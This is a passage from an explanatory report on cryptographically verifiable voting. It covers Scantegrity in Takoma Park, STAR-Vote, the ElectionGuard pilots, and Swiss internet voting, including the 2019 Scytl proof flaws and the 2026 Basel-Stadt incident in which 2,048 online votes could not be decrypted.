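The city certified the results of a full hand count, which found 1,681 votes in the mayor's race, 48 more than the scanners had read. The scanners missed these votes because some voters had made their marks outside the ovals, which city law accepts. People found the missed votes by examining the paper ballots, since the proofs could show only that the total matched what the scanners had recorded.

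### Who checked, and whether it was enough

About 66 voters, almost 4 per cent, checked their codes on the website before the deadline. MIT News reports that the team had needed 2 per cent, and that the city clerk, Jessie Carpenter, would have liked more. *Scantegrity II Mock Election at Takoma Park* (Sherman, 2009) reports that 31 per cent checked in the trial election. The trial's voters were volunteers at a festival, voting for a tree, and were probably more curious than the average voter.

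Carback and colleagues concluded that 66 checks were enough to detect, with high probability, any fraud large enough to change an outcome. This is clearly right for the mayor's race. The winner led by 336 votes, so an attacker would have had to switch 169 to change the result. By the formula in the Helios section, the chance that none of those votes would have been checked is about 0.1 per cent. The ward races were much smaller. In Ward 6, where Fred Schultz beat Navid Nasr by 138 votes to 61, switching 39 votes would have reversed the result. If voters there checked at the same rate as the rest of the city, the chance that none of the 39 would have been checked is about 22 per cent. The hand count gave some protection here that the online checks did not.

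Only one voter complained about a code. He had read a digit as 0 where the website showed an 8, and asked the city to print the codes more clearly. He added that a less trusting person would take the mismatch as proof that his vote had been altered. The officials later revealed the codes on every voted ballot, and Adida and Zagórski verified the commitments, so the voter had almost certainly misread the digit. Illegible printing could still cause trouble in a bitter election, because it gives honest voters a reason to report fraud.

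The team also surveyed 271 voters as they left. Most found the system easy to use, and most agreed that being able to check their vote online increased their confidence in the result. But quite a few had not realised that they could check, or that they had to write down the codes to do so. Some had skipped the instructions because they "knew how to vote." The voters most confident in Scantegrity liked the idea of verification but did not understand in detail why it worked. Carback and colleagues called it "a humbling experience" to see how hard it was to explain the most basic points. Five of the twelve poll workers returned a questionnaire, and one wondered whether the system was worth the extra trouble.

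### Results from the laboratory

The Houston experiment by Acemyan and colleagues, described in the Helios section, also tested Scantegrity II and gives a worse impression of it. But the low completion rate combines results for Scantegrity II, Helios and Prêt à Voter, so it can't be compared directly with the experience in Takoma Park, where poll workers could help anyone who was stuck.

Longer ballots also take more work to check. A voter in Houston who wanted to check everything had to check 27 contests. The verification card in Takoma Park had room for at most six codes, for up to three ranked choices in each of two contests. Even there, a few voters worried about how much copying a longer ballot would require, and American ballots in November of an even year are usually much longer. Poll workers suggested giving voters a receipt so that they would not have to copy anything. Sherman, Fink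 and colleagues took up this idea in *Scantegrity III* (2011), which proposed a station that prints the receipt automatically.

### The 2011 election and the end of the project

Takoma Park used Scantegrity again in November 2011, when turnout was 18.2 per cent, according to the city. The University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), where part of the team was based, announced two additions that filled gaps left in 2009.

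The first, Remotegrity, was for absentee voters. In 2009 they had received ballots without online verification numbers, partly because posting a special pen to each of them was expensive. The team also feared that someone with a ballot at home could use special equipment to read the hidden codes and make false accusations. Remotegrity combined postal ballots with a website so that voters could detect a change to their vote, whether by a virus or a corrupt official, and prove it to others. The city tested the system in public in June 2011. Kiser (2011) wrote in *Internet Voting 2.0 and Other Advances in Election Technology in Takoma Park* that hackers remained an enormous concern if voters were ever to cast their ballots online. The second addition, Audiotegrity, was an audio interface for people who have difficulty marking paper. In 2009 the city had released the team from a promise to pursue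 an accessible device.

The city stopped using Scantegrity after 2011 and does not appear to have published a reason. Nothing in the record of 2009 suggests that the system failed, and both the Board of Elections and the Scantegrity team were largely satisfied when they met after the election. A more likely explanation is that nobody was selling it. The city council chooses the voting system by ordinance (City of Takoma Park, *Ordinance 2022-30*, 2022), so someone had to be ready to supply and support Scantegrity whenever the city needed it. In 2009, a group of academics did this without payment from the city, printing the ballots themselves on unreliable machines. For the 2020 election, the city clerk asked vendors for quotes (Carpenter, *Single Reading Ordinance Approving a Contract for Ballot Programming, Scanning and Tabulation*, 2020). Carpenter had been one of the four trustees in 2009,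 so the city had not simply forgotten about verifiable voting.

Takoma Park also had a freedom to experiment that larger jurisdictions lack. A Maryland city may choose the voting system for its own elections, but county, state and federal law governs the equipment for all other elections. Another Maryland city, College Park, hosted a pilot of a later cryptographic system, ElectionGuard, in its 2023 election. The Center for Civic Design's *ElectionGuard 2023 College Park Survey Report* (2024) evaluated it.

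## STAR-Vote and ElectionGuard: adding cryptography to American polling places

Takoma Park's experiment depended on researchers who supplied a voting system for free. Travis County, Texas, which includes Austin, wanted something more permanent, so it asked academics to design a verifiable system and then invited companies to build it. The design, STAR-Vote, combined an encrypted tally with paper ballots that officials could audit. The county gave it up in 2017 without using it. Microsoft has since taken a different approach with ElectionGuard, free software that voting-machine companies can add to their existing products.

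### What Travis County wanted

Travis County had used paperless DREs made by Hart InterCivic since 2001. When the county clerk, Dana DeBeauvoir, looked for a replacement about ten years later, nothing on the market met her needs. According to the Austin Chronicle, she told a conference of computer scientists, "I want your help. We need to make something better." In 2012, Dan Wallach of Rice University assembled a team that included Josh Benaloh, who had devised the cast-or-challenge check, and Philip Stark, who had developed risk-limiting audits.

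*STAR-Vote* (Bell, Benaloh and colleagues, 2013) lists the county's requirements. Officials did not want hand-marked ballots, because they had struggled with unclear marks. Voters could use any polling place in the county, so each one might need thousands of different ballots, some with 100 contests or more. The machines also had to keep working through a power cut. A 26-kilogram backup battery could run a laser printer for only about ten minutes, enough for some 60 ballots, so the team chose low-power thermal printers. To save money, the county wanted ordinary commercial hardware instead of specialised voting machines. These requirements ruled out Scantegrity II, which needs hand-marked paper, and Helios, which runs in a web browser.

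### How STAR-Vote was meant to work

When Alice signs in at the polling place, she gets a five-digit code that brings up the right ballot on any free terminal. She makes her choices on the screen, and the terminal prints a paper ballot that lists them in plain words. It also prints a receipt with a code of 16 to 20 characters, which it computes from her encrypted vote.

Alice can now put the paper ballot in the ballot box or hand it back to a poll worker. If she puts it in the box, her encrypted vote counts only after a scanner reads the ballot's serial number. If she hands it back, officials later decrypt that vote and publish it, so she can compare it with her choices. This is a cast-or-challenge check, but Alice doesn't have to know that. Unlike in Helios, where a voter must deliberately choose to challenge, anyone who spoils a ballot by mistake in STAR-Vote also tests the terminal. Election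 monitors could also test terminals by printing and spoiling ballots throughout the day.

Each receipt also helps reveal tampering with earlier votes on the same terminal. The terminal computes each code from the encrypted vote, its own identification number and the code on the previous receipt. If someone deleted Alice's vote, every later code from that terminal would change and no longer match the receipts of the people who voted after her.

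After the polls close, trustees decrypt the total as in Helios. Officials then run a risk-limiting audit, comparing each paper ballot they draw with its electronic record. The most efficient audits need a record for every ballot, but publishing whole ballots would endanger secrecy. A coercer could tell Alice to vote for a particular mayoral candidate and mark an unusual pattern in the minor contests, then search the published ballots for that pattern.

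STAR-Vote avoids this by publishing a separate list of votes for each contest. The terminal prints a random identifier on every paper ballot and combines it with the name of each contest to compute a different code for each list. A ballot with the identifier 5821, for example, might appear as K7 in the list for mayor and as Q2 in the list for sheriff. An auditor holding the paper ballot can compute both codes and check both votes, but nobody else can tell that K7 and Q2 belong to the same person. Because each ballot has an identifier, officials also don't need to keep the ballots in order. Bell and colleagues had seen people drop batches of ballots and be unable to put them back in sequence.

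Each method makes up for weaknesses in the other. The audit can correct the outcome if the encryption software fails, and it can catch a terminal whose paper and electronic records disagree, even if no voter challenges the terminal. The encrypted record lets Alice confirm that her vote is in the count, which an audit of a sample cannot do.

However, a corrupt terminal could print the wrong candidate on Alice's paper ballot and encrypt the same wrong vote. The records would then agree, and only Alice could notice the error, by reading the printed ballot. Bell and colleagues acknowledged that voters are not very good at this. In Wisconsin Election Integrity's essay *The Election Guard we need isn't one that Microsoft can provide*, the author reports watching about 200 people use ballot-printing machines at six polling places in Madison and Milwaukee in 2020, and none of them checked the printed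 ballot.

### Twelve bids and no complete system

In 2013, Bell and colleagues wrote that the design was largely settled and that development would soon begin. They had deliberately put off the question of how the system would pass state and federal certification. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Travis County, Texas, Building New Voting System* (2015) reports that the county asked companies for suggestions in 2015. The county called for bids in late 2016 and divided the work into five parts so that several companies could build the system together.

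Austin Monitor's *STAR-Vote collapses* (2017) reports that twelve bidders responded, but no combination of their proposals made a complete system. According to the Travis County Clerk's *STAR Vote* (2017), nobody had offered the basic software that sets up ballots, handles postal votes and adds up the results. Companies had been selling such software for 30 years, but the county would have had to write its own, as well as the new encryption software. The county's governing commissioners rejected all the bids on 26 September 2017.

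The established companies had this software but little reason to give it away. Partly to avoid annual licence fees, the county wanted STAR-Vote to be open source, meaning that others could read and reuse the code. DeBeauvoir called this the main problem and said that the market did not want to build a system with "a low-revenue model". Two of the largest American vendors, Election Systems & Software (ES&S) and Dominion, still seem to have taken part in the bidding. The Texas Attorney General (2017) named them among ten organisations in a letter about public access to a set of bids, apparently those for STAR-Vote.

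The clerk's office also blamed a lack of money and time. The county had put up $4 million and asked foundations, universities, companies and Congress for more. It would have had to set up a new organisation, finish the software and get it certified while its old machines were wearing out. From 2012 until it stopped, the county spent just over $330,000 in money and staff time.

The purchase price is a less convincing explanation. An early report in the Austin Monitor put STAR-Vote at $8.1 million. By October 2017, the county expected it to cost $10–12 million, still less than the $14–16 million expected for a standard product. In August 2018, the commissioners unanimously chose a standard system from ES&S. That system cost about $8.2 million, or $9.7 million with other equipment, according to Government Technology's *Travis County, Texas, Takes Partial Credit for National Move Toward Paper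 Trail*. This was much less than the county had expected, although these figures leave out the licence fees that STAR-Vote was meant to save.

With the new machines, voters make their choices on a touchscreen, check a printed record and feed it into a scanner. The county also committed to risk-limiting audits, which only three states required by law at the time. It kept the paper and the audit from STAR-Vote but gave up the encrypted tally and the voter's receipt. Hart, which lost the second round of bidding, said it had offered a system in keeping with STAR-Vote's aims and could have delivered it on time. DeBeauvoir disagreed, because Hart's system was not yet certified.

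DeBeauvoir believed that STAR-Vote had pushed vendors to develop machines with a paper trail. Wallach was more critical of the vendors, telling the Austin Chronicle that they could have used the team's unpatented design at any time since 2013. He had foreseen some of the difficulty in an earlier essay, *End-to-end crypto works. Now what?*, which argued that vendors ignored cryptographic voting because few customers asked for it and certification was slow and expensive. He suggested that a government-funded nonprofit should write the software and companies should make the hardware.

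### ElectionGuard: cryptography as an add-on

Microsoft started the ElectionGuard project in 2018 and announced it in 2019. It requires much less of vendors than STAR-Vote did, because they keep their own machines and software and Microsoft supplies only the cryptography, free of charge. *ElectionGuard* (Benaloh, Naehrig and colleagues, 2024) describes this separation as the project's main innovation. Three of the paper's four authors, including Benaloh and Wallach, had also worked on STAR-Vote.

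In a polling place with scanners, Alice marks a paper ballot and feeds it into the vendor's machine. The machine reads her choices and passes them to ElectionGuard, which encrypts them and returns a confirmation code for her receipt. She can then either cast the ballot or challenge it, in which case the machine returns it to her. At the end of the day, the vendor's software counts the votes as usual, while ElectionGuard produces a second, encrypted tally that anyone can check.

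Much of the cryptography comes from Helios and earlier systems. ElectionGuard calls its trustees guardians and requires only a set number of them to be present to decrypt the result.

The small-number example in the Helios section, where the secret key was 3, can illustrate a threshold that lets any two of three trustees decrypt. The straight line 3 + 2x has a height of 3 at position 0. Its heights at positions 1, 2 and 3 are 5, 7 and 9, and each trustee receives one of these. Two points determine a line, so any two trustees can work out the height at position 0, which is the key. One trustee alone learns nothing about the key, because lines through a single point can have any height at position 0.

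The trustees can decrypt without revealing their shares to each other. In the Helios example, the key holder raised 6 to the power of 3, which left a mask of 9. Now the trustee with share 5 publishes 6⁵, which leaves 2, and the trustee with share 7 publishes 6⁷, which leaves 3. Since 2 × 5 − 7 = 3, anyone can get the mask by squaring the first result and dividing by the second. Dividing by 3 means multiplying by 8 in this arithmetic, because 3 × 8 = 24, which leaves 1. The mask is therefore 2² × 8 = 32, which leaves 9 as before.

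If decryption should require three trustees, a curve that takes three points to determine replaces the line. Nobody in ElectionGuard ever sees the whole shared line or curve. Each trustee secretly makes their own and sends each of the others one point on it, and everyone adds up the points they have received.

ElectionGuard also has a published specification, so that outsiders can write their own programs, called verifiers, to check an election. Benaloh and colleagues wanted writing a verifier to be "a reasonable project for a first class in programming", so they used ordinary whole-number arithmetic instead of elliptic curves, which are more complicated but common in modern encryption.

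Fitting ElectionGuard into a real voting machine was still hard. *End-to-End Verifiability in Real-World Elections*, a 2023 report by Microsoft and its partners, describes more than a year of work with Hart, the third-largest American voting-machine vendor. Hart's scanner took over four minutes to process the first test ballot, and engineers had to reduce this to less than a second. They also had to change ElectionGuard to accept ballots with too many marks in a contest, because many places allow voters to cast them.

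### Three pilots

The first pilot took place in Fulton, Wisconsin, with equipment from Ben Adida's nonprofit, VotingWorks. Preston, Idaho, and College Park, Maryland, later used Hart scanners.

| | Fulton | Preston | College Park |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 18 February 2020 | 8 November 2022 | Three days, 25 October to 5 November 2023 |
| Ballots | 398 | 111 | 962 |
| Code lookups | Unknown | Unknown | About 150–450, equal to 16–47% of ballots, including repeat lookups |
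| Paper check | Full hand count, which matched | Full hand count, which matched | No hand count reported |
| Problems | Four voters reported wrong votes on their printed ballots; no independent verifier | A printing fault stopped at least one voter from looking up a ballot | Incomplete software; the verifier failed at first; postal ballots left out |

Officials in Fulton treated the election as a test. The Wisconsin Elections Commission's *Wisconsin Partners with Microsoft and VotingWorks for Pilot Test* (2020) announced beforehand that officials would count every paper ballot by hand. The count took about 15 minutes and matched both electronic tallies. A poll worker also asked each voter to read the printed ballot before scanning it. Four voters found a wrong vote, and Wisconsin Election Integrity complains that officials blamed the voters without checking the machines. The voters probably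 did make the mistakes, but the officials had no evidence of this.

In Preston, voters could choose between the ElectionGuard scanner and the usual ballot box, and about half chose the scanner. MITRE, a nonprofit research organisation, wrote a verifier and confirmed the encrypted tally. Researchers interviewed ElectionGuard users, 73 per cent of whom said they planned to look up their code.

Voters' plans to check their codes are a poor guide to whether they do. *ElectionGuard in College Park City Elections in 2023* (Quesenbery, Baumeister and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 43 per cent of voters in College Park planned to use their code, yet more voters there than in Preston visited the lookup website. The site recorded 52 successful lookups by people who scanned the printed QR code, and between 100 and 400 by people who typed in their code. It did not record how many different people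 made these lookups, so the true share of voters may be well below the 16 to 47 per cent in the table. That share was probably still higher than the 4 per cent who checked in Takoma Park, where voters had to copy their codes by hand.

Far fewer voters challenged a ballot to test whether the scanner had encrypted the right choices. In College Park, only four did. If the scanner had falsified one ballot in ten, four random challenges would have had about a 66 per cent chance of missing the fraud. Comparing the two tallies would not have exposed it, because ElectionGuard encrypts whatever choices the scanner sends it. A corrupt scanner could have shown voters their real choices on its screen while sending the same false votes to both tallies. Fulton and Preston guarded against this by counting the paper ballots.

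Many voters also misunderstood the challenge. In a survey after the College Park election, 13 per cent of voters said they had challenged a ballot. Quesenbery and colleagues think most of them were remembering the scanner's review screen, which showed them their choices before they cast their ballots. Voters liked this screen more than any other part of the new system, but it was a feature of Hart's scanner and unrelated to the encryption. In the same survey, the Center for Civic Design found that ElectionGuard had raised the confidence of 49 per cent of respondents and made no difference to 36 per cent.

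### When a check fails

ElectionGuard (2023), the project's account of the College Park pilot, explains that the developers stopped changing the software before it was finished so that they could meet the election deadline. As a result, outsiders could not carry out several of the checks in the specification, including the check that no encrypted ballot contained more votes than allowed. On election night, MITRE's verifier reported a failure because it and the election software used different versions of a formula. The partners couldn't change the election software after the vote, so they changed the verifier, which then passed the election.

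*Requirements for ElectionGuard version 1.91 Verifiers* (Liskov and Wilhelm, 2023) sets out the rules that verifiers for this election had to follow, in a version amended three days after the vote. The explanation for the mismatch is plausible, and anyone can still download the election record and test it. But a candidate who narrowly lost would have had good reason to object that the organisers changed the test after the system failed it.

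Voters raised the same issue of dispute resolution. One asked the interviewers in College Park, "But what if it hasn't been counted? What do you do then?" Wisconsin Election Integrity argues in its essay that the state's officials would have no answer, because only a losing candidate within one percentage point of the winner can demand a recount, and no law requires officials to act on complaints from voters whose codes are missing. Benaloh agreed with the essay's author that ElectionGuard would have little value if officials released the encrypted records only after certifying the result.

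The essay concludes that the hand count in Fulton provided all the proof the town needed, without any new technology. That conclusion is fair for 398 ballots with two contests. A large county would need to count a sample instead of every ballot, and voters at home would still have to trust the people who handled the paper. But the argument shows why it can be hard to persuade a town to adopt cryptography when it already has paper ballots and is willing to count them.

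### The missing route to certification

Most American vendors need certification before they can sell a machine widely. Urban Milwaukee's *Wisconsin Partners with Microsoft and VotingWorks for Pilot Test* notes that the Fulton system was not certified for ordinary use in Wisconsin, so state staff tested it separately for the pilot. The federal Election Assistance Commission (EAC) publishes the Voluntary Voting System Guidelines. Version 2.0, approved in February 2021, requires software independence and accepts either paper records or end-to-end cryptography as a way to achieve it.

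Officials and vendors have long experience testing paper-based machines, but they had no comparable procedure for systems that rely on cryptography. In January 2023, almost two years after the EAC approved the guidelines, the process for evaluating cryptographic methods was still a proposal. Until such a process existed, a vendor could not win federal certification for a paperless cryptographic system. All three pilots used paper ballots, so their machines did not depend on cryptography for software independence. Using paper makes ElectionGuard easier to introduce, but it also lets vendors meet the guidelines without ElectionGuard.

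Microsoft and its partners objected to the proposed process in their report on Preston. They pointed out that an encryption method could pass a review on paper and still be useless in a real scanner, as the four-minute test ballot had shown. They also feared that every improvement to the method would require another long review. Instead, they asked the EAC to approve systems that had worked in a real election, provided that at least one independent verifier had confirmed the result.

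A successful pilot is good evidence that voters and poll workers can use a system, but much weaker evidence that it would withstand an attack, since nobody is known to have attacked any of these small elections. College Park would arguably have met the partners' test, even though its software was unfinished and it passed the verifier only after a change. Benaloh and colleagues themselves give a reason for expert review when they warn that the details of shared keys are hard to get right and that Belenios, a widely used voting system, relied on an incorrect proof. The EAC would do better to require both an expert review and a real-world trial.

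Hart also saw the pilots as trials of an unfinished product. After the Preston pilot, it said the technology could not yet handle all common types of voting and needed better protection against human error. The developers of the College Park software warned against using it in any other election. In 2024, Benaloh and colleagues reported further uses in Utah, in leadership elections in the US Congress and in civic votes in a suburb of Paris. It is unclear whether any vendor has since begun to sell ElectionGuard as part of a standard voting machine, or who maintains the software in 2026.

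### Leaving the checking to auditors

Later designs have combined cryptography with paper audits for people who vote far from home. Ballots mailed by American soldiers overseas often arrive too late to count, and email is fast but insecure. *MERGE* (Adida, Caron and colleagues, 2024) proposes sending each vote both by mail and electronically. A soldier votes at a polling place on a military base, where the system produces a paper ballot and an encrypted electronic copy. The soldier mails the paper ballot, and the electronic copy goes straight to a bulletin board.

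Officials at home include the electronic copy in the preliminary results but don't trust it. A risk-limiting audit usually happens days or weeks after the election, which gives the paper ballot more time to arrive. If the audit selects that ballot, officials compare the paper with the electronic copy. If the paper hasn't arrived, they make a pessimistic assumption about what it would have shown, so that the missing ballot can't make a wrong outcome look right. Adida and colleagues proved that the audit still keeps to its risk limit. However, many missing ballots could force a full hand count, which officials would have avoided by leaving those votes out from the start.

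MERGE uses ElectionGuard's encryption but drops one of its main features, so soldiers cannot check that the bulletin board shows the right vote for them. The audit instead limits the chance that wrong votes change the winner. Adida and colleagues chose this design partly because ordinary voters may skip cryptographic checks or do them incorrectly. Voters must still check that their paper ballots are correct, and the method depends on the post not losing or altering them. MERGE remains a research proposal, and its designers do not claim that any American jurisdiction has the laws or procedures needed to run it.

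Devillez and colleagues proposed a related design for voters who receive a ballot electronically and return it on paper. According to Adida and colleagues, it adds cryptographic checks to postal voting but does not send an electronic copy ahead of the paper ballot. It therefore makes postal votes verifiable but does not help those that arrive late.

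## Switzerland: internet voting with verifiability required by law

Switzerland lets some citizens vote over the internet with no paper ballot, whereas MERGE lets a soldier vote electronically because a paper ballot follows in the post. Swiss law requires cryptographic verifiability instead of paper. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *E-Voting*, 15 of the country's 26 cantons (regional states) have offered internet voting to part of their electorate since 2004, in more than 300 trials.

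### Why the law requires proofs

Most Swiss voters vote from home. In Basel-Stadt, the canton around the city of Basel, 96.3 per cent of voters in the federal vote of September 2026 voted by post, according to Kanton Basel-Stadt's *Schlussresultat der eidgenössischen und kantonalen Abstimmung vom 27. September 2026* (2026). A relative or vote buyer can watch somebody fill in a postal ballot, so Switzerland had already accepted, by allowing postal voting, the risk of coercion that kept Helios out of government elections.

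Swiss citizens abroad often receive their voting papers too late to return them in time by post. In 2006 the Federal Council, the national government, wanted online voting to serve mainly these citizens and put "security before speed", according to Année Politique Suisse. Online voting lets them return their votes without the post, but Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026) points out that the codes they need to vote online still come from Switzerland by post.

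An online vote leaves no paper for officials to count by hand or sample in an audit, so they would have nothing to compare the vote with if software changed it on the way. From 2014, federal rules therefore allowed larger trials only for systems with better checks. A canton could offer internet voting to all its voters only if the system had "complete verifiability", which meant that voters could check their own votes and auditors could check the count. This gave Swiss Post, the state-owned postal company, a commercial reason to build one.

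The ordinance that came into force in July 2022 requires complete verifiability for every trial, however small. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Examination of systems* sets out three further demands:

- The federal government must commission independent examinations. Experts study the cryptographic design, the software and the way Swiss Post and the cantons run the system, and they also try to break in.
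- The cantons must ensure that the source code and documentation are public.
- The cantons must offer a permanent bug bounty, a reward for anyone who reports a flaw.

A canton also needs a basic licence from the Federal Council and a separate authorisation from the Federal Chancellery for each vote. The licences cap the share of resident voters who may take part, usually at 30 per cent of the canton's electorate.

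### From the code sheet to the count

Before a vote, Alice receives a sheet of codes by post. It contains a key for logging in, a four-digit return code for each possible answer, a confirmation key and a final code. Every voter's codes are different.

Suppose Alice answers yes to a question. Her computer encrypts the answer and sends it to four machines called control components. Each holds a different secret, and together they calculate the return code for her answer without learning what the answer is. The code appears on her screen. If it matches the one printed beside "yes", she types in the confirmation key, and the final code confirms that her vote is in the electronic ballot box.

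A virus on Alice's computer could change her answer to "no", but the control components would then send back the code for "no". To hide the change, the virus would have to show her the code for "yes", which she has only on paper. A guess would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right.

This check requires less of voters than the cast-or-challenge check in Helios. Alice compares two short numbers, and she tests the vote that will count instead of one she has to throw away. If the codes differ, she can stop before confirming and vote on paper, without having to prove to anyone that her computer altered her vote. But she has to trust the people who generated and printed the codes, because a virus with access to a copy of her sheet could change her vote and still show her the code she expects. Nobody can measure how many voters compare their codes, since they do it at home on paper.

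Helios adds up encrypted votes, but that works poorly for Swiss parliamentary elections, in which voters can combine candidates from several parties' lists. The Swiss system instead shuffles the encrypted votes and then decrypts each one. A control component shuffles them by changing their order and the appearance of every vote. In the Helios example, Alice's encrypted vote was (16, 8). Encrypting a 0 with the random number 2 gives (16, 2). Multiplying the two pairs, part by part, gives (3, 16). This looks like a different vote but still decrypts to 1, because adding 0 doesn't change the vote.

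Each control component shuffles the whole list in turn and attaches a zero-knowledge proof that it has not added, dropped or altered any votes. As long as one component's shuffle stays secret, nobody can link a decrypted vote to a voter. Swiss Post runs all four components, so dividing the work protects better against a hacker or one dishonest employee than against the company itself.

The canton performs the last step on offline computers. Two passwords restore its part of the decryption key. The canton's election administrators hold one, and the electoral commission that supervises the vote holds the other. According to the Canton of Neuchâtel's *Incident à Bâle-Ville* (2026), a review that five cantons wrote, the commission also acts as the auditor that federal law requires. It checks the proofs with a separate program. The public can read that program's code but, unlike in a Helios election,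 can't download the encrypted votes and run the program on them. Swiss "complete verifiability" is weaker than end-to-end verifiability because citizens must rely on the commission to check the count.

### The proof that could pass on a false count

In early 2019, four cantons were using an older Swiss Post system that had return codes but no public proof of the count. Swiss Post was preparing a completely verifiable successor developed by the Spanish company Scytl. Swiss Post invited hackers to attack the new system from 25 February to 24 March and released the source code beforehand.

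Sarah Jamie Lewis, Olivier Pereira and Vanessa Teague read the code and found that the proof of correct shuffling could pass even if a control component had replaced votes. Pereira had helped run the Helios election at Louvain. Rolf Haenni in Bern and Thomas Haines in Norway found the same flaw independently.

The flaw was in the commitments. Before a control component receives a random challenge, it must commit to numbers that describe its secret new order. Its later answers must fit these numbers, which should stop it from making up an order to suit the challenge.

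The arithmetic from the Helios section can show what went wrong. To commit to a value v, the control component picks a random number r and publishes 4^r × 12^v. If v is 2 and r is 3, the result is 18 × 6 = 108, which leaves 16. To open the commitment, it reveals the 2 and the 3, and anyone can repeat the calculation.

But 12 is a power of 4, because 4⁵ leaves a remainder of 12. Anyone who knows this can lower v by 1 and raise r by 5 without changing the result. With v = 1 and r = 8, the calculation is 9 × 12 = 108, which also leaves 16, so the same published number can be opened as either 2 or 1.

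Anyone can find the 5 by trial and error when the numbers are small, but nobody can at realistic sizes unless they knew the power from the start. Software can ensure that nobody knows it by deriving the second number from a public text in a way that everyone can repeat. Scytl's code instead picked a secret power and raised the first number to it, so whoever ran that step could keep a copy of that power. A dishonest operator could then have replaced votes, waited for the challenge and opened the commitments to whatever values made the auditors' program report a valid proof for the false list.

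The Swiss Federal Chancellery announced the flaw on 12 March. Its *Media releases* stressed that the flaw did not let anyone break into the system and did not affect the four cantons. An attacker would have needed control of a machine inside Swiss Post, but this was weak reassurance, because the purpose of the proof was to protect the count in exactly that situation.

### A second flaw and the withdrawal

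The researchers then found a mistake that did affect the system in use. Alice's computer sends her answer in two encrypted forms, one for the count and one for calculating the return code, with a zero-knowledge proof that the two match. As in Helios, the software should compute the challenge from the numbers in the proof, but Scytl's software left some of them out. A virus could therefore fix the challenge first and then choose the missing numbers to fit it. Alice would see the correct return code while her computer sent a meaningless vote that nobody could count. The same omission in the new system weakened the proof of correct decryption.

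On 29 March, the Chancellery and Swiss Post announced that the system would not be available for the vote on 19 May. Swissinfo reported that this affected Basel-Stadt, Fribourg, Neuchâtel and Thurgau, while six cantons could keep using a separate system built by Geneva. The Chancellery had no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw in earlier votes. This lack of evidence is fairly convincing, because exploiting the flaw would have produced meaningless votes that showed up at decryption.

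In June 2019, the Federal Council dropped its plan to make internet voting a regular way to vote. Geneva also shut down its own system that year because of the cost and the way the risks were shared, according to Inside IT's *Genf will E-Voting-Versuche wieder aufnehmen* (2026). Switzerland then had no internet voting in federal votes until 2023.

### Did the cryptography fail, or did openness work?

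Supporters of publication can point out that outsiders found the shuffle flaw within weeks, before anyone had used the new system in an election. Outsiders could not examine the older code in this way while it was secret. Days before a state election, the electoral commission of New South Wales in Australia, which used related Scytl software, learned from the Swiss discovery that its own system had the same flaw.

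But luck also played a part in finding the flaws. Swiss Post had released the code only to people who accepted restrictions on how they could disclose flaws. Lewis, Pereira and Teague refused and worked from a copy that was circulating online. Swiss Post admitted that the shuffle flaw had been known since 2017 and that Scytl had failed to correct it fully. Paid expert review had therefore not been enough to get a known fault repaired, and the flaw in the return codes had gone unnoticed through years of real votes.

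Both kinds of proof are sound if programmers follow the published designs. The errors were in how the software generated a number and computed a challenge, and voters depend on that software. A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the people who run the count only if somebody competent has examined the program that checks it. In 2019, a handful of specialists did this work, mostly unpaid. They found the flaws because the system was open to inspection, but a published proof that nobody had studied would have given false confidence.

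The redesign followed this reasoning. The government consulted Swiss and foreign experts in 2020, while Swiss Post took over development from Scytl and later published the code without the earlier restrictions. In the first independent examinations, published in April 2022, experts found the system significantly improved but still in need of substantial work. Trials resumed in June 2023, and the Chancellery has continued to publish examination reports, most recently in May 2026.

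The bug bounty also uncovered a flaw in 2022, when the security researcher who leads the programme's ranking, and who wrote Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery*, reported that a malicious USB stick could make the system run an attacker's code. Swiss Post has since fixed the flaw. Four years later, USB sticks caused trouble again, in a part of the process that the canton was responsible for.

### Basel-Stadt loses 2,048 votes

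On 5 March 2026, three days before a federal vote, officials in Basel-Stadt found during a preparatory step that they might be unable to open the electronic ballot box. About 10,300 citizens abroad and 30 residents with disabilities were entitled to vote online. The box held about 1,800 votes when the canton told the public on Friday afternoon, and 2,048 when the canton gave up on Saturday evening. In Grosser Rat Basel-Stadt's *Interpellation Nr. 24 (März 2026) betreffend «USB-Gate»* (2026), a member of the cantonal parliament asked why the canton had not closed the online channel at once.

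The encrypted votes were intact, but the administrators' password was missing. The cantons' review describes the usual safeguards. A computer generates two random passwords of 50 characters each, so that nobody can memorise both. Officials store each password on three PIN-protected USB sticks, and ten wrong attempts permanently erase a stick. The administrators keep their three sticks in a safe that should open only when two people are present. During preparation, they also decrypt a test ballot box to check that everything works.

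The canton's spokesman, Marco Greiner, told Swissinfo that officials had tried three sticks, "all with the correct code, but none of them worked". As in the IACR election, losing the key made the votes unreadable. Zero-knowledge proofs can show that a count is correct, but they can't replace a lost key. Basel reported its result without the online votes.

The federal results were too clear for the missing votes to have changed any of them, and there was no cantonal question on the ballot. If the margin had been narrower, officials might have had to repeat the vote. Christine D'Souza, a former Basel politician living in France, stood outside the city hall with a sign saying "My vote doesn't count." Another voter abroad asked for a replacement ballot as soon as she heard the news, but learned that it was too late to get one.

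### Accident, mistake or sabotage

Bluewin's *Electronic votes probably cannot be counted in the canton of Basel-Stadt* reports that the canton at first saw no sign of outside manipulation. Days later, the public prosecutor opened criminal proceedings. According to Swissinfo's *Basel e-voting glitch leaves 2,000 votes uncounted*, police specialists had found indications that raised "an initial suspicion of electoral fraud". That suspicion is a reason to investigate, but it is far from establishing that anyone committed a crime. The canton commissioned an outside investigation and suspended online voting until the end of 2026. The other cantons were still waiting for the investigation's findings on 9 June, and Basel does not appear to have published them since.

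The Reversemode researcher doubts that three secure sticks could fail at once by accident. He suggests that someone with access to them may have deliberately entered wrong PINs until the sticks erased themselves, perhaps to discredit internet voting. He is right that independent faults are a poor explanation. If each stick had a 1 per cent chance of failing on its own, all three would fail together once in a million votes. But the same officials normally set the PINs and keep all three sticks in the same safe, so a single mistake in recording or entering a PIN could also have ruined every copy. The public evidence does not show whether the cause was a mistake or sabotage. Swissinfo's later report, *E-voting authorised in three cantons for July 14 vote*, blames "irregularities in the use" of the sticks, which fits either.

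Officials have insisted that the incident had nothing to do with Swiss Post's system. The political scientist Michael Hermann disagrees and argues that a voting system must be secure enough to rule out human error. No system can fully meet that standard, but his criticism is fair here. The design made the count depend on a canton keeping two passwords, so keeping them was part of the system. The official examinations also covered the cantons' procedures, and Basel was among the cantons that OCD CH audited for the Chancellery.

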